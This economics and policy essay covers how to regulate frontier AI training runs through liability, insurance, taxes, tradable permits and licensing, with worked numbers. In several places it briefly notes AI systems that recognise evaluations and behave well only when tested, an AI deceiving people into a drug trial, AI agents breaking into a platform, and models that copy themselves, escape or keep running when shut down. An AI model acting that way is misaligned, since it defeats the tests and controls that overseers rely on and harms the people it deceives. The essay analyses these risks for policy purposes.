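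These incidents show that a model can harm outsiders before its developer releases it. A public authority that controlled only releases would have had no occasion to step in. The incidents are not a sound basis for estimating p, since a break-in at a software platform is far less severe than a million deaths.

### Electricity and jobs

A data centre that buys a lot of electricity may raise its neighbours' bills. Economists treat much of that increase as a transfer rather than a true externality, because the power companies that sell at the higher price gain as much as the neighbours lose. Air pollution from the extra generation is a true externality unless the generator pays for it. The cost of new power lines is also a true externality when the local utility spreads it over all its customers instead of charging the data centre.

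The same distinction applies to jobs. If a translator loses clients to a cheaper model, the clients' savings match her loss, much as a rival's loss matches B. But outsiders do bear the cost of her unemployment benefits and lost taxes. Acemoglu goes further in *Harms of AI*, arguing that companies may automate work excessively and push wages down without making anyone more productive, though he also says there is no conclusive evidence that this harm is imminent or substantial. Even when a loss is only a price change, it still harms the translator, who can't buy insurance against her profession disappearing.

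For a single training run, these effects are probably small compared with the expected loss from a catastrophe. A certain loss of $0.2bn from pollution has the same expected value as a 0.002% chance of losing $10tn.

### The break-even probability

The run's social value is $4bn − p × $10tn, which is zero when p is 0.04%, or one in 2,500. Investors expect to gain $2bn before liability and stand to lose $200bn, so they fund the run whenever p is below 1%. If p is between 0.04% and 1%, they fund a run that makes society worse off.

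Nobody can measure p finely enough to say whether a run is above or below 0.04%. Showing with 95% confidence that catastrophes occur in fewer than one in 2,500 runs would take about 7,500 comparable runs without one. Developers have carried out perhaps a few dozen frontier runs, each producing a model unlike the last. Engineers estimate the risk of a rare reactor accident by combining the failure rates of pumps and valves that they have tested thousands of times, but a language model has no such parts. Tests of the whole model are also less informative than they look, because models may recognise when someone is evaluating them, as Anthropic concedes in its prospectus. Hindustan Times cites this as an admission that the company can't fully check its models' safety.

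Approving the run therefore requires a guess at p, just as rejecting it does, and critics reasonably object that anyone can get the verdict they want by guessing higher or lower. But someone who is 90% sure that the run is harmless, and thinks there is a 10% chance that p is 1%, has an average p of 0.1%. That implies an expected harm of $10bn, which is too high to approve the run. They would have to be at least 96% sure that it was harmless to approve it.

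However, this reasoning applies equally to speculative benefits. A guess that the model has a 0.1% chance of preventing a $10tn pandemic would cancel out a guess of equal expected harm.

Amodei's estimate covers AI as a whole, so it doesn't settle the matter either. If developers together carried out 250 more frontier runs, each with a 0.04% risk, the total risk would be nearly 10%. Someone who accepts the bottom of his range could therefore think that an average run is at the break-even point, though the catastrophe in question would be far larger than $10tn. Anthropic might reply that its runs reduce the total risk because they keep a careful developer in the lead. In that case, p would be negative for its runs and higher for its rivals'.

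### How much risk the benefits could justify

Jones approaches the problem from the other end by asking how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for much faster growth. In his simpler model, society decides how many years to use an advanced AI. Each year raises everyone's consumption by a fraction g and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. It is worth using the AI for another year as long as

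δ × v ≤ g

where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States v is about 6, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and a typical person consumes about $40,000 a year.

Suppose growth g is 10% a year and the extinction risk δ is 1% a year. The risk is then as bad as losing 6% of a year's consumption, while the growth is worth 10%, so society should go ahead. As people get richer they have more to lose, so v rises, and they should stop once it reaches 10. When that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption declines. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's wellbeing (log utility), they should continue for 40 years. They would be 55 times richer if they survived, but the chance of extinction would be one in three. If the benefit declines faster (a risk aversion of 2), they should stop after four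 and a half years, having become 57% richer and run a 4% risk of extinction.

If δ is 2% instead, the risk costs 12% of consumption from the outset, and society shouldn't use the AI at all under either assumption. With log utility, doubling δ therefore changes the best policy from 40 years of AI to none, and Jones admits that both values of δ are "completely made up".

His second model treats AI as a single gamble that society either takes or declines, so it doesn't use an annual risk. It gives the highest one-time risk of extinction that is worth accepting.

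| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half as many deaths each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (close to log utility) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In this model, people with a risk aversion of 2 or more would accept only a small risk of death even for infinite wealth, because there is a limit to how much good money can do them. They would accept a larger risk for a chance to live to 200 instead of 100, because they would be risking years of life to gain more years, which don't lose their value as people get richer.

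Jones points out that poor people gain more from each extra dollar, so they should be willing to take larger risks for growth than rich people. By this argument, investors and founders, who are mostly very rich, should be more cautious about extinction than a farmer in a poor country, though they also collect far more of the profit.

Jones's limits are much higher than the 0.04% in the ledger because he weighs the risk against benefits that transform the world economy, whereas the hypothetical run brings society $4bn. To apply his results to one run, a licensing authority would have to decide how much of the transformation and how much of the risk to attribute to that run.

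In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones concluded that it would be worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year on safety, according to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025). That is about $300bn a year in the United States. For comparison, Hindustan Times reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. At that rate, its safety work would have used less than $0.4bn of computing in the first half of 2026.

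*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) arrives at a figure ten times higher. It estimates that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to remove the risk completely, even at the low probabilities it attributes to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic of AI doom. Nobody knows how to remove the risk completely. Both estimates show that safety could be worth far more than developers spend on it, though how much of the extra spending would make AI safer is a separate question.

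### Going slowly in order to learn

Society may also be able to find out how dangerous AI is before depending on it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, and an industry that has adopted it may then be unable to switch back. The better the technology is, the more damage it would do. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of one, so it is better to start with the safest industries and add the others later.

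In their numerical example, the technology starts with a 20% chance of being harmful. If it is harmful, the disaster comes after 20 years on average, does damage worth one to five times the output of the industries using the technology, and leaves half of those industries unable to stop using it. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is harmful would have fallen to about 8%. The best policy takes about 40 years to introduce the technology everywhere if the technology raises growth by 0.6 percentage points, and almost 60 years if it raises growth by 1.8 points.

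There are two reasons a better technology should spread more slowly. It would do more damage, and if the economy will grow very fast for a very long time, a delay of a few years is a small loss compared with losing that future. If the damage is smaller than the technology's own output, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage, the same error that investors make in the ledger. Companies may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, AI that spreads disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company that uses it early.

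The argument for going slowly depends on a simplifying assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, that society learns about the danger at the same speed however many industries use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that if people learn about harms by using AI, it is generally better to adopt it faster, especially if they can reverse that decision later. This seems right for biased hiring software or unreliable medical advice, because people can discover the faults through use, and an employer or hospital can then stop using the system. Learning through use doesn't help with a catastrophe that has no small-scale warning signs, because people would learn about the harm only after it had happened.

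João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), study the case where developers have limited liability and nobody knows an algorithm's external effects in advance. They find that neither mandatory approval nor mandatory testing is enough to produce the best outcome. If testing is cheap, mandatory testing combined with liability comes close to that outcome. Tests can catch the algorithms whose damage would exceed what the developer can pay, and liability gives the developer a reason to worry about the rest. But this only works if the tests reveal the danger, and they would not if a model detected that it was being tested and behaved well for that reason.

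### Deaths that a delay would cause

Refusing or postponing a run can also cause deaths. In Jones's more optimistic scenario, AI cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year. In a country of 340 million people, each year of delay would then lead to 1.7 million additional deaths, more than the catastrophe in the ledger would cause.

No single run is likely to do anything like that, but a modest medical benefit would change the verdict. If the model behind the hypothetical run led to treatments that saved 1,000 lives, and the $8bn in S didn't already include them, S would rise by $10bn and the break-even probability would rise from 0.04% to 0.14%. If a regulator refused the run, nobody could identify the 1,000 patients, because nobody would know which treatments the model would have found.

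A delay may also increase other dangers. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that postponing very advanced AI gives researchers more time to make it safe, but leaves humanity exposed for longer to risks that AI could reduce, such as those from synthetic biology. He concludes that delay helps if the risk from AI is large compared with all other risks.

The value of a delay depends on how long it lasts and what people do with it. Suppose a year of safety research cut p from 0.2% to 0.02% at no extra cost. The expected harm would fall to $2bn, and the run would be worth $2bn to society, or about $1.7bn after discounting for the wait, compared with −$16bn if it started immediately. If the year produced no progress on safety, society would have to choose between the same bad run and none, and any patients the model could have helped would have waited a year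 without benefit.

### What developers stand to lose

Another objection to this account is that developers already have strong reasons to avoid a catastrophe. Anthropic told investors that it could lose customers and revenue if its models were misused, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* (2026), a Spanish-language report. A developer also has much more to lose than the cash it could pay in damages. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5tn in autumn 2026, and a catastrophe traced to one of its models would probably wipe out nearly all of that.

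If shareholders would lose $1.5tn, a 0.2% risk gives them an expected loss of $3bn, which is more than the $2bn they expect to gain from the run. They would refuse to fund it even if no regulator intervened. If the run did go ahead, they would want the developer to spend about $0.7bn on safety. A valuable company is therefore much safer than you would expect from its bank balance, which may partly explain why developers spend money on safety at all.

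The discipline is still incomplete. Shareholders with $1.5tn at stake would fund the run at any risk below about 0.13%, but society loses once the risk exceeds 0.04%. Some of the reputational damage would also fall on competitors, because the public and Congress would probably blame the whole industry for one developer's disaster. The discipline is weakest in a company already in trouble. If investors valued the developer at $300bn, a 0.2% risk would cost them only $0.6bn, and they would fund the run hoping it would save the company.

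## Making investors pay for harm through liability, taxes and tradable permits

At a 0.2% risk of catastrophe, investors fund the hypothetical run because they count only $0.4bn of its $20bn expected harm. A government could make them pay for the rest and still let them decide whether to fund the run. Investors would still use what they know about customers and costs, but someone else would set the price of the risk.

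| | What the developer pays for | Who sets the amount |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Harm that has already happened | A court, afterwards |
| Corrective tax | The risk, or something that stands in for it, such as computing power | Legislators or officials, beforehand |
| Tradable permits | The right to part of a fixed total of some activity | Buyers and sellers, once officials have fixed the total |

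### Strict liability

Americans harmed by an AI system can already sue, but they usually have to prove negligence. The law professor Gabriel Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts examine only a very narrow set of choices when deciding whether someone was careful. If a driver runs someone over, the court asks whether he was speeding or texting, not whether his trip was worth the danger to other people. A court is likewise unlikely to ask whether a developer should have trained a model at all.

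The law instead imposes strict liability for a few activities, such as blasting rock with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. Weil wants courts or legislators to extend strict liability to the training and release of powerful models that nobody fully understands. Victims would still have to show which model harmed them, but they wouldn't have to identify a precaution the developer failed to take.

Strict liability is attractive because no official needs to estimate p. The developer, which knows its model best, makes its own estimate and pays for any harm that results. But this fails when the harm exceeds what the developer can pay. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) lists other gaps. Nobody could easily sue over misinformation that slightly damages an election. If one developer publishes details that help its competitors catch up, and the leader then cuts corners to stay ahead, a court won't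 hold the first developer responsible. Governments can often exempt themselves from lawsuits, so liability would do little to restrain a nationalised developer.

Lawyers disagree about how much AI governance should rely on liability. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think liability should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the central problem, which is that developers impose risks on people who have no say in them.

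### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also make developers buy liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a summary of his law review article, explains that the amount required would depend on a model's predicted capabilities before training and its measured capabilities before release. A training run could go ahead only if an insurer sold the developer a policy it could afford. Insurers would in effect act as private licensing authorities with their own money at stake. This would help most when a developer's leaders underestimate the danger.

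It is hard to decide how much insurance the law should require. For the rest of this section, let p be 0.04%, the level at which the hypothetical run has zero net value to society. Expected harm is then $4bn. Suppose the law requires $300bn of insurance on top of the developer's own $200bn. A fair premium would be $0.12bn and the developer's own expected liability is $0.08bn, so it would bear $0.2bn, or 5% of the expected harm. Making it bear all of the expected harm would require $9.8tn of cover. No insurer could sell that much, so the requirement would amount to a ban, even on a run with a tiny p.

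Insurance can help much more with moderate losses than with catastrophes. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, although insurers are adding exclusions as those losses mount. A policy that covered even a small part of a catastrophe would give the insurer a reason to inspect the developer's precautions. But the insurer, like a judgment-proof developer, would ignore any damage above its maximum payout.

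### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's most original proposal is to collect payment for catastrophes before they happen. Courts would award punitive damages, which come on top of compensation, when an AI system does limited harm in a way that shows it could easily have caused a disaster. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial can't find enough volunteers, so it manipulates people into joining, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. The drug company can afford to compensate them. But the deceit suggests that a more capable system with the same fault might have done something far worse, so the court would also charge for that risk.

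If near misses are n times as common as catastrophes, a developer pays for the full risk when it must pay H/n for each near miss on top of ordinary compensation.

| Near misses per catastrophe (n) | Punitive damages needed each time | Can a developer with $200bn pay? | Share of expected harm it bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10bn | Yes | All |
| 50 | $200bn | Just | All |
| 10 | $1tn | No | A fifth |

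Weil makes the same point using the figures 1,000 and 10, and concedes that his proposal works badly if near misses are rare. Nobody knows what n is for frontier AI. If a model behaves well until it can do enormous damage, n is zero for that danger. For such cases, Weil would consider requiring approval in advance, as the FDA does for drugs.

A court would find it hard to apply Weil's rule to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It would have to decide which larger disaster the break-in resembled and how likely that disaster had been. One expert witness could honestly estimate the damages at almost nothing, and another at tens of billions of dollars.

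Developers might also learn to prevent the near misses without making catastrophes less likely, for instance by training a model to stop the small deceptions that people notice. Weil accepts this in the discussion below the summary, and would award punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the small harm would also reduce the large risk. The proposal also faces legal obstacles, because American courts currently award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct and have never based them on injuries that didn't happen. Weil thinks legislation is a more likely route than the courts.

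### What nuclear operators pay

Since 1957, the United States has had a special liability system for catastrophic nuclear accidents. The Price-Anderson Act requires reactor owners to pay for nuclear damage to the public and, after a severe release, to give up most of their legal defences. In return, the law limits what they owe.

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains how the limit on nuclear liability works. Each site carries $500m of private insurance. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all 95 covered reactors contribute up to $158m per reactor. The insurance and contributions together provide about $15.5bn, or $16.3bn with a 5% surcharge. Congress decides whether anyone pays for damage beyond that. In 2024 it extended the system to the end of 2065.

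No American accident has gone beyond the first layer. The worst, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers about $71m. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, insurance adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses, and the fund repaid lost wages. The system has done well at compensating people quickly. But the Fukushima disaster of 2011 did more than $90bn of damage to the public, whereas the limit for a similar American accident involving three reactors would be $47.8bn.

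Price-Anderson is much weaker as a deterrent. If an accident at a company's only reactor does $16bn of damage, the company's share of the second layer is about $166m, or about 1% of the damage. Any other owner of one reactor pays the same. The company would also lose a plant worth billions, which is probably a better reason to be careful. Sharing the bill gives owners a reason to watch each other. After Three Mile Island, the industry set up its own body to inspect plants, though fear of tougher regulation was surely a motive as well.

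If five AI developers with $200bn each shared liability for any catastrophe one of them caused, victims could collect $1tn instead of $200bn. The developer responsible would still lose no more than $200bn, so its own incentive to be careful wouldn't improve. The other four would want to inspect its work, which would be awkward because they are its competitors.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, but notes that limiting liability doesn't limit the harm itself. Weil argues against copying nuclear energy's liability limit, because it makes sense only if the aim is to compensate victims, and for AI the more important aim is to prevent the catastrophe. The original reason for the limit doesn't apply to AI either. In the 1950s, utilities and their suppliers wouldn't build reactors without it, whereas investors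 have put more than $100bn into Anthropic with no such protection.

Price-Anderson also raises the question of whether a developer that obeys every safety rule should still be open to lawsuits. Three US federal appeals courts protect nuclear companies that met federal standards, a fourth doesn't, and the Supreme Court declined to settle the disagreement in May 2026, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Leaves Door Open to State-Law-Based Tort Liability for Nuclear Licensees* (2026). If obeying the rules were a complete defence for AI developers, they would have no financial reason to do more than the rules require, even when they knew of a danger the regulator had missed.

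### The right tax on the hypothetical run

The main advantage of a corrective tax over liability is that a developer can pay a $4bn tax before training but can't pay $10tn in damages after a catastrophe. The main drawback is that officials have to work out how much to charge.

The obvious amount to charge investors is the expected harm, pH. At p = 0.04%, the charge for the hypothetical run would be $4bn. Investors expect to make $2bn from the run, so they would expect to lose $2bn after the charge and would cancel it. Society would lose nothing, because the run is worth nothing to it at that probability. If p were a little lower, the run would benefit society, but investors would still cancel it.

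| Probability of catastrophe | Expected harm | Value to society | Investors' profit after a charge for harm alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1bn | $3bn | $1bn |
| 0.03% | $3bn | $1bn | −$1bn |
| 0.04% | $4bn | zero | −$2bn |
| 0.20% | $20bn | −$16bn | −$18bn |

At 0.03%, the charge stops a run that would have made society $1bn better off. It makes the same mistake at every p between 0.02% and 0.04%, because investors pay for the harm but still can't collect the $8bn of benefits to others. They also keep the $6bn of profit they take from rivals. The right charge takes account of both:

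pH + B − S = 4 + 6 − 8 = $2bn.

This leaves investors with exactly zero. If the developer pays pH + B − S, investors' profit always equals the run's value to society, so they make the right decision. At p = 0.01% the formula gives −$1bn, so the state should pay the developer. The economist James Buchanan warned in 1969 about a related mistake. Taxing a company with market power for all of its pollution can make matters worse, because the company already sells too little.

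In practice there is a good case for charging for harm alone, because officials would have as much trouble checking S as they do with subsidies. Leaving out S and B lowers the cut-off from 0.04% to 0.02%, and an error of a factor of two is small compared with the uncertainty about p. If S were much larger than $8bn, though, the harm-only charge would stop many more good runs.

The charge also has to fall when the developer makes its model safer. Suppose $1bn of safety work would halve the risk to 0.02%. Under a flat $2bn charge, the developer would save almost nothing by doing the work, but a charge based on the risk would drop from $2bn to zero. The developer would then spend $1bn to save $2bn, and the run would become worth $1bn both to its investors and to society. But somebody has to assess the risk of each model to set such a charge.

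### What Faivre and Cen would tax

Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, survey the options without recommending any particular tax. They give three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harm, to share its gains and costs more evenly, and to pay for oversight. The best tax depends on which of these a government cares about.

Their clearest candidate for discouraging harm is a charge on the electricity and water that data centres use. Utilities already measure both, and the damage to neighbours rises with use. They also consider a tax on AI services, either per token (a small chunk of text) or as a share of the price, which could replace some of the payroll tax lost when software takes over a job. A tax on services would not apply to training. A tax on purchases of data-centre computing would cover training, but large companies could avoid it by building their own data centres,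 unless the tax also covered computing they supply to themselves.

They propose no corrective tax for catastrophes because they consider the probability and size of the harm inherently speculative. They suggest that a tax on unusually high profits may be appropriate, since it would fall on the companies that gain most from very large models, but they admit that it wouldn't put a price on any particular harm.

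If the state takes half of any profit above the return investors require, it collects $1bn from the hypothetical run in the ledger, and investors keep the other $1bn and go ahead. They would also go ahead at a 0.2% risk, when the run costs society $16bn. Such a tax stops no runs, good or bad, but it could pay for a lot of supervision. Congress set aside at most $10m in fiscal 2026 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests frontier models, so the tax on this one run would fund the center at that level for a century.

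Taxes have a political advantage in the United States because Congress can pass them by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most other laws need 60 votes in the Senate. Virginia's legislators have already approved a tax on data centres' electricity. But companies lobby over taxes and can move to avoid them. If training its model abroad cost an extra $1bn, the developer would do so to escape a $2bn charge, and the catastrophe could still reach the country it had left. Faivre and Cen note that customers are harder to move than computers. A government could therefore tax sales to its own residents wherever the developer trained the model, though a model's sales don't reliably indicate how dangerous it is.

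Faivre and Cen also think that taxing some harms, such as discrimination, may be wrong in principle, because a price implies that a company may do the harm if it pays. Many people would feel the same about a risk of mass death. But any rule that lets some runs go ahead accepts some risk, whether or not it puts a price on that risk.

### Tradable permits and *AI Cap-and-Trade*

In a pollution market, officials cap the total tonnes of a gas that companies may emit and issue permits for that amount. A company that can cut its emissions cheaply does so and sells its spare permits to one that can't. The cap fixes total emissions, and trading moves the cuts to the companies that can make them at the lowest cost.

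Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, adapt tradable permits to AI, mainly to save energy and help smaller companies and academics compete. They mention safety only as a side benefit, because they worry about a few companies controlling very advanced AI. They would require permits for the power used to answer customers' questions but not for training, because they fear that limiting training would damage research.

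Officials would choose a benchmark for the power needed per unit of computing. Each large company would receive free permits equal to its output of computing times the benchmark. Officials could adjust this amount, for example to reward clean energy. If the benchmark is one unit of power per unit of computing, a company that does 100 units of computing gets 100 permits. If its systems need only 80 units of power, it can sell the other 20 permits or save them for later. If they need 120, it has to buy 20 more.

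Their main result is a theorem about how much computing a company chooses. In the model, more computing, x, improves performance at a diminishing rate that depends on a constant k, and each unit costs a. Without permits, the company chooses

x = (k/a)<sup>1/(k+1)</sup>

and with permits that trade at a price b, it chooses

x = (k/(a + b))<sup>1/(k+1)</sup>

which is always smaller. With k = 1, a = 0.01 and b = 0.03, for instance, computing falls from 10 units to 5. Their simulations vary the costs and find the same reduction. They also find that a company can end up better off than before if it receives enough free permits.

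The theorem shows, unsurprisingly, that companies use less computing when it costs more. The model takes the permit price as given instead of deriving it from a cap, and it leaves out customers and rivals. More importantly, the proposed formula doesn't fix the total amount of computing. A company that does more computing qualifies for more free permits, and one that halves the power it needs per operation can do twice as much computing with the permits it has. The formula may suit a policy aimed at efficiency, but it would not limit dangerous capabilities.

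A government that wanted to use permits for safety would have to cap training and probably auction permits to train. The permits would go to the developers that expected the most profit, including profit taken from rivals. A developer might also buy permits to leave them unused. In the hypothetical run, each month of lead is worth $1bn, so if a rival's run would shorten the lead by three months, the developer would pay up to $3bn for the permit the rival needs.

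### When a limit works better than a price

If officials knew everything, a tax and a cap would work equally well. For example, if a charge of $4bn per run led investors to fund six runs a year, auctioning six permits a year would lead to a price of $4bn each. In "Prices vs. Quantities" (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman asked which is better when officials don't know how much the activity is worth to the companies.

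Suppose officials think that a sixth run would earn investors $4bn and that each run earns $1bn less than the one before. The true profit on each run is equally likely to be $2bn higher or $2bn lower. With a $4bn tax per run, investors fund eight runs if profits are higher and four if they are lower. With a cap of six runs, they fund six in either case. The example leaves out spillovers and business stealing. The table gives the average loss compared with the best possible number of runs.

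| Expected harm from an extra run | Loss with a $4bn tax | Loss with a cap of six |
|---|---|---|
| Always $4bn | zero | $2.0bn |
| $4bn for the sixth run, rising by $2bn with each further run | $2.7bn | $0.7bn |

When every run does the same harm, the tax is better, because more runs should go ahead if they turn out to be more profitable. When harm rises steeply, it is important not to go far beyond six runs, and only the cap prevents that. Weitzman's general formula for the advantage of a tax over a cap is

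σ² × (c − d) ÷ 2c²

where σ² is the variance of officials' error about profits, c is how fast the profit from an extra run falls, and d is how fast the harm from an extra run rises. A cap is better whenever d is larger than c. Uncertainty about the harm itself doesn't appear in the formula. It affects how strict officials should be, but they have to rely on the same average estimate whether they set a tax or a cap.

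Many people who worry about AI believe that harm rises steeply past some point, such as when a model can design a pandemic virus or improve itself without help. That favours a limit over a tax, provided officials know roughly where the point is. If it could be almost anywhere, the expected harm rises gradually and the case for a limit weakens. But the most profitable models are also likely to be the most dangerous, because both profit and danger come from capability. A tax would then allow extra runs when they do the most harm. Robert Stavins showed in 1996 that this kind of link between benefit and harm favours limits on quantity.

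Officials could both tax all frontier runs and forbid those above some level of danger. Weitzman's argument concerns how much of an activity takes place, but one run above that level could matter more than ten below it, and a cap on the number of runs would allow that one.

### Is computing power a good measure of danger?

Officials can't observe p, so a tax or cap on training would probably apply to computing power, the proxy Belfield proposes for licensing. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, agrees that regulators can track large runs through the chips and energy those runs need, but warns that the size of a run is becoming a worse guide to what the model can do.

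One reason is that training methods keep improving. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a developer needs only an eighth of the computing to match the same performance two years later. If officials had taxed the hypothetical run $2bn based on its computing, the developer of an equally capable and equally dangerous model would owe $0.25bn two years later. Officials could raise the rate eightfold to make up the difference, but the developer of a new frontier model would then pay eight times as much per unit of computing, whether or not the model was more dangerous.

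Developers also have other ways to make models more capable. When Caputo wrote in early 2025, companies were reportedly disappointed with the gains from enlarging the first and biggest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They had begun to improve models by letting them reason for longer before answering, which uses computing after training is over. A tax on the final training run would miss this computing and most of the experiments that precede the run. A tax on all of a developer's computing would cover both, but it would also fall on safety tests and on low-risk models, such as those that forecast the weather.

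A tax on computing would make computing a worse measure of danger, because it would reward developers for finding ways to use less. Bornstein and Bedi offer DeepSeek as an encouraging example. American export controls limited its access to the best chips, and it arguably responded by inventing methods that need less computing. Such methods save electricity, but they could also undermine attempts to limit dangerous capabilities by limiting computing.

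Computing power still works fairly well for the first developer to reach a new capability, which has usually needed a very large run, but it works badly for developers that follow a year or two later with cheaper methods. Officials could use computing power to decide which developers must have their models tested, then set the charge according to the results. Faivre and Cen discuss a similar idea, lower taxes for models that do well on safety benchmarks, and warn that companies may learn to pass the tests while barely reducing the risk. Developers would have a strong reason to try this if $2bn depended on the result.

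## How a licence for frontier AI would work

A licensing authority can refuse a training run no matter how much the developer offers to pay, whereas a tax allows any run the developer is willing to pay for. In nearly every current proposal, though, officials could refuse a run only on safety grounds, and investors would still decide whether the model is worth its cost.

### From Altman's testimony to the first bills

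In May 2023 Altman asked senators for a licensing agency that would also write safety standards, and for outside experts to check that developers met them. One of his examples was a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet. In July 2023 Markus Anderljung and more than 20 co-authors, some of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published a fuller plan called *Frontier AI Regulation*. They shared Belfield's worries about unexpected abilities and theft, and also thought developers can't reliably prevent misuse after release. They wanted experts to write safety standards, developers to tell regulators what they were building, and an authority to enforce the standards. The strongest enforcement they considered was requiring developers to get a licence to release a frontier model, and possibly another to train one.

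Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senators who led the hearing, included a licensing agency in the plan for AI law they published that September. Altman later changed his mind, telling another Senate committee in May 2025 that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before a release.

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. According to Fortune (2026), developers would have to submit their most advanced models for testing and risk assessment before deployment. The Energy Department would run the tests, and a developer that released a model without taking part would owe at least $1m a day. But the bill doesn't set a score that models must reach, so it would require testing without creating a licence.

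### Where in a project officials could step in

The later officials step in, the more they know about the model and the more the developer has already spent.

| Form of control | What officials can examine | What the developer of the hypothetical run loses if they refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to train | A forecast from smaller runs | The $2bn profit it expected, plus any computing it can't cancel |
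| Approval to release | The finished model | The $12bn margin, after spending $10bn |
| Licence for the company | Its security, staff and record | The whole business |
| Court order to stop | A model in use, and evidence that it is dangerous | About $1bn for each month of lead |

Belfield's scheme includes the first three. Most of the bills before Congress rely on the second and the fourth.

### Which models would need permission

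The hypothetical run would meet every trigger in the current bills, since it costs $10bn and would use well over 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The triggers differ in how they treat cheaper models.

The Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a total that includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial change to the model (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Including later training partly answers Caputo's worry that developers now improve their models after the first stage of training. The definition doesn't mention experiments before a run, or the computing a model uses to reason while answering a customer.

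Other triggers depend on money. Anthropic showed members of Congress its own draft bill in October 2026. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the framework behind it, which covers only companies that train very large models and either earn more than $500m a year from AI or spend more than $1bn a year on AI research. Auditors can check revenue and spending far more easily than capability. But a small company with a very good method would escape these triggers. The model that DeepSeek reported training for about $5m used roughly 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a thirtieth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

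A third approach is to define the dangerous capability itself. The Sanders-Casar bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to accelerate AI research, to get into secured systems without authorisation, and to keep running when a person tries to shut the model down. Models already in use show some of these abilities. Claude writes more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code, according to The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026), and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The ban might therefore apply to products people already pay for, depending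 on how many criteria a model has to meet. Officials also can't be sure a model meets a capability trigger until somebody has trained it.

### What the developer submits and who checks it

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and let outside organisations review their work, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). BillTrack50, which publishes unofficial summaries of bills, says that large developers would face an annual audit of whether they follow their own safety plan, and very large ones would also face continuing assessments of whether the plan is good enough. For example, a company that followed a plan with no test for cyberattacks could pass the audit but fail the assessment.

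Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would license the organisations that make these assessments and could revoke their licences. Developers would not need a licence.

Fathom (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for this model, argues that a law can't keep up with AI if it fixes one method of testing. It prefers a single public standard, "the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk", with competing verifiers who improve their methods over time. But two verifiers can disagree in good faith about what is adequate, and a developer that can choose between them has a reason to pick the more lenient one. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Developers then couldn't pay for a favourable result, but an evaluator may still be lenient in the hope of being hired again.

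The government could set the tests instead. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a process led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to test and verify models. Every developer would face the same test, so none could choose a more lenient one. Officials would have to keep changing it, though, because developers would learn what it contained. The majority leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate Senate bill. The main dispute is over who runs the safety tests, according to *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts.

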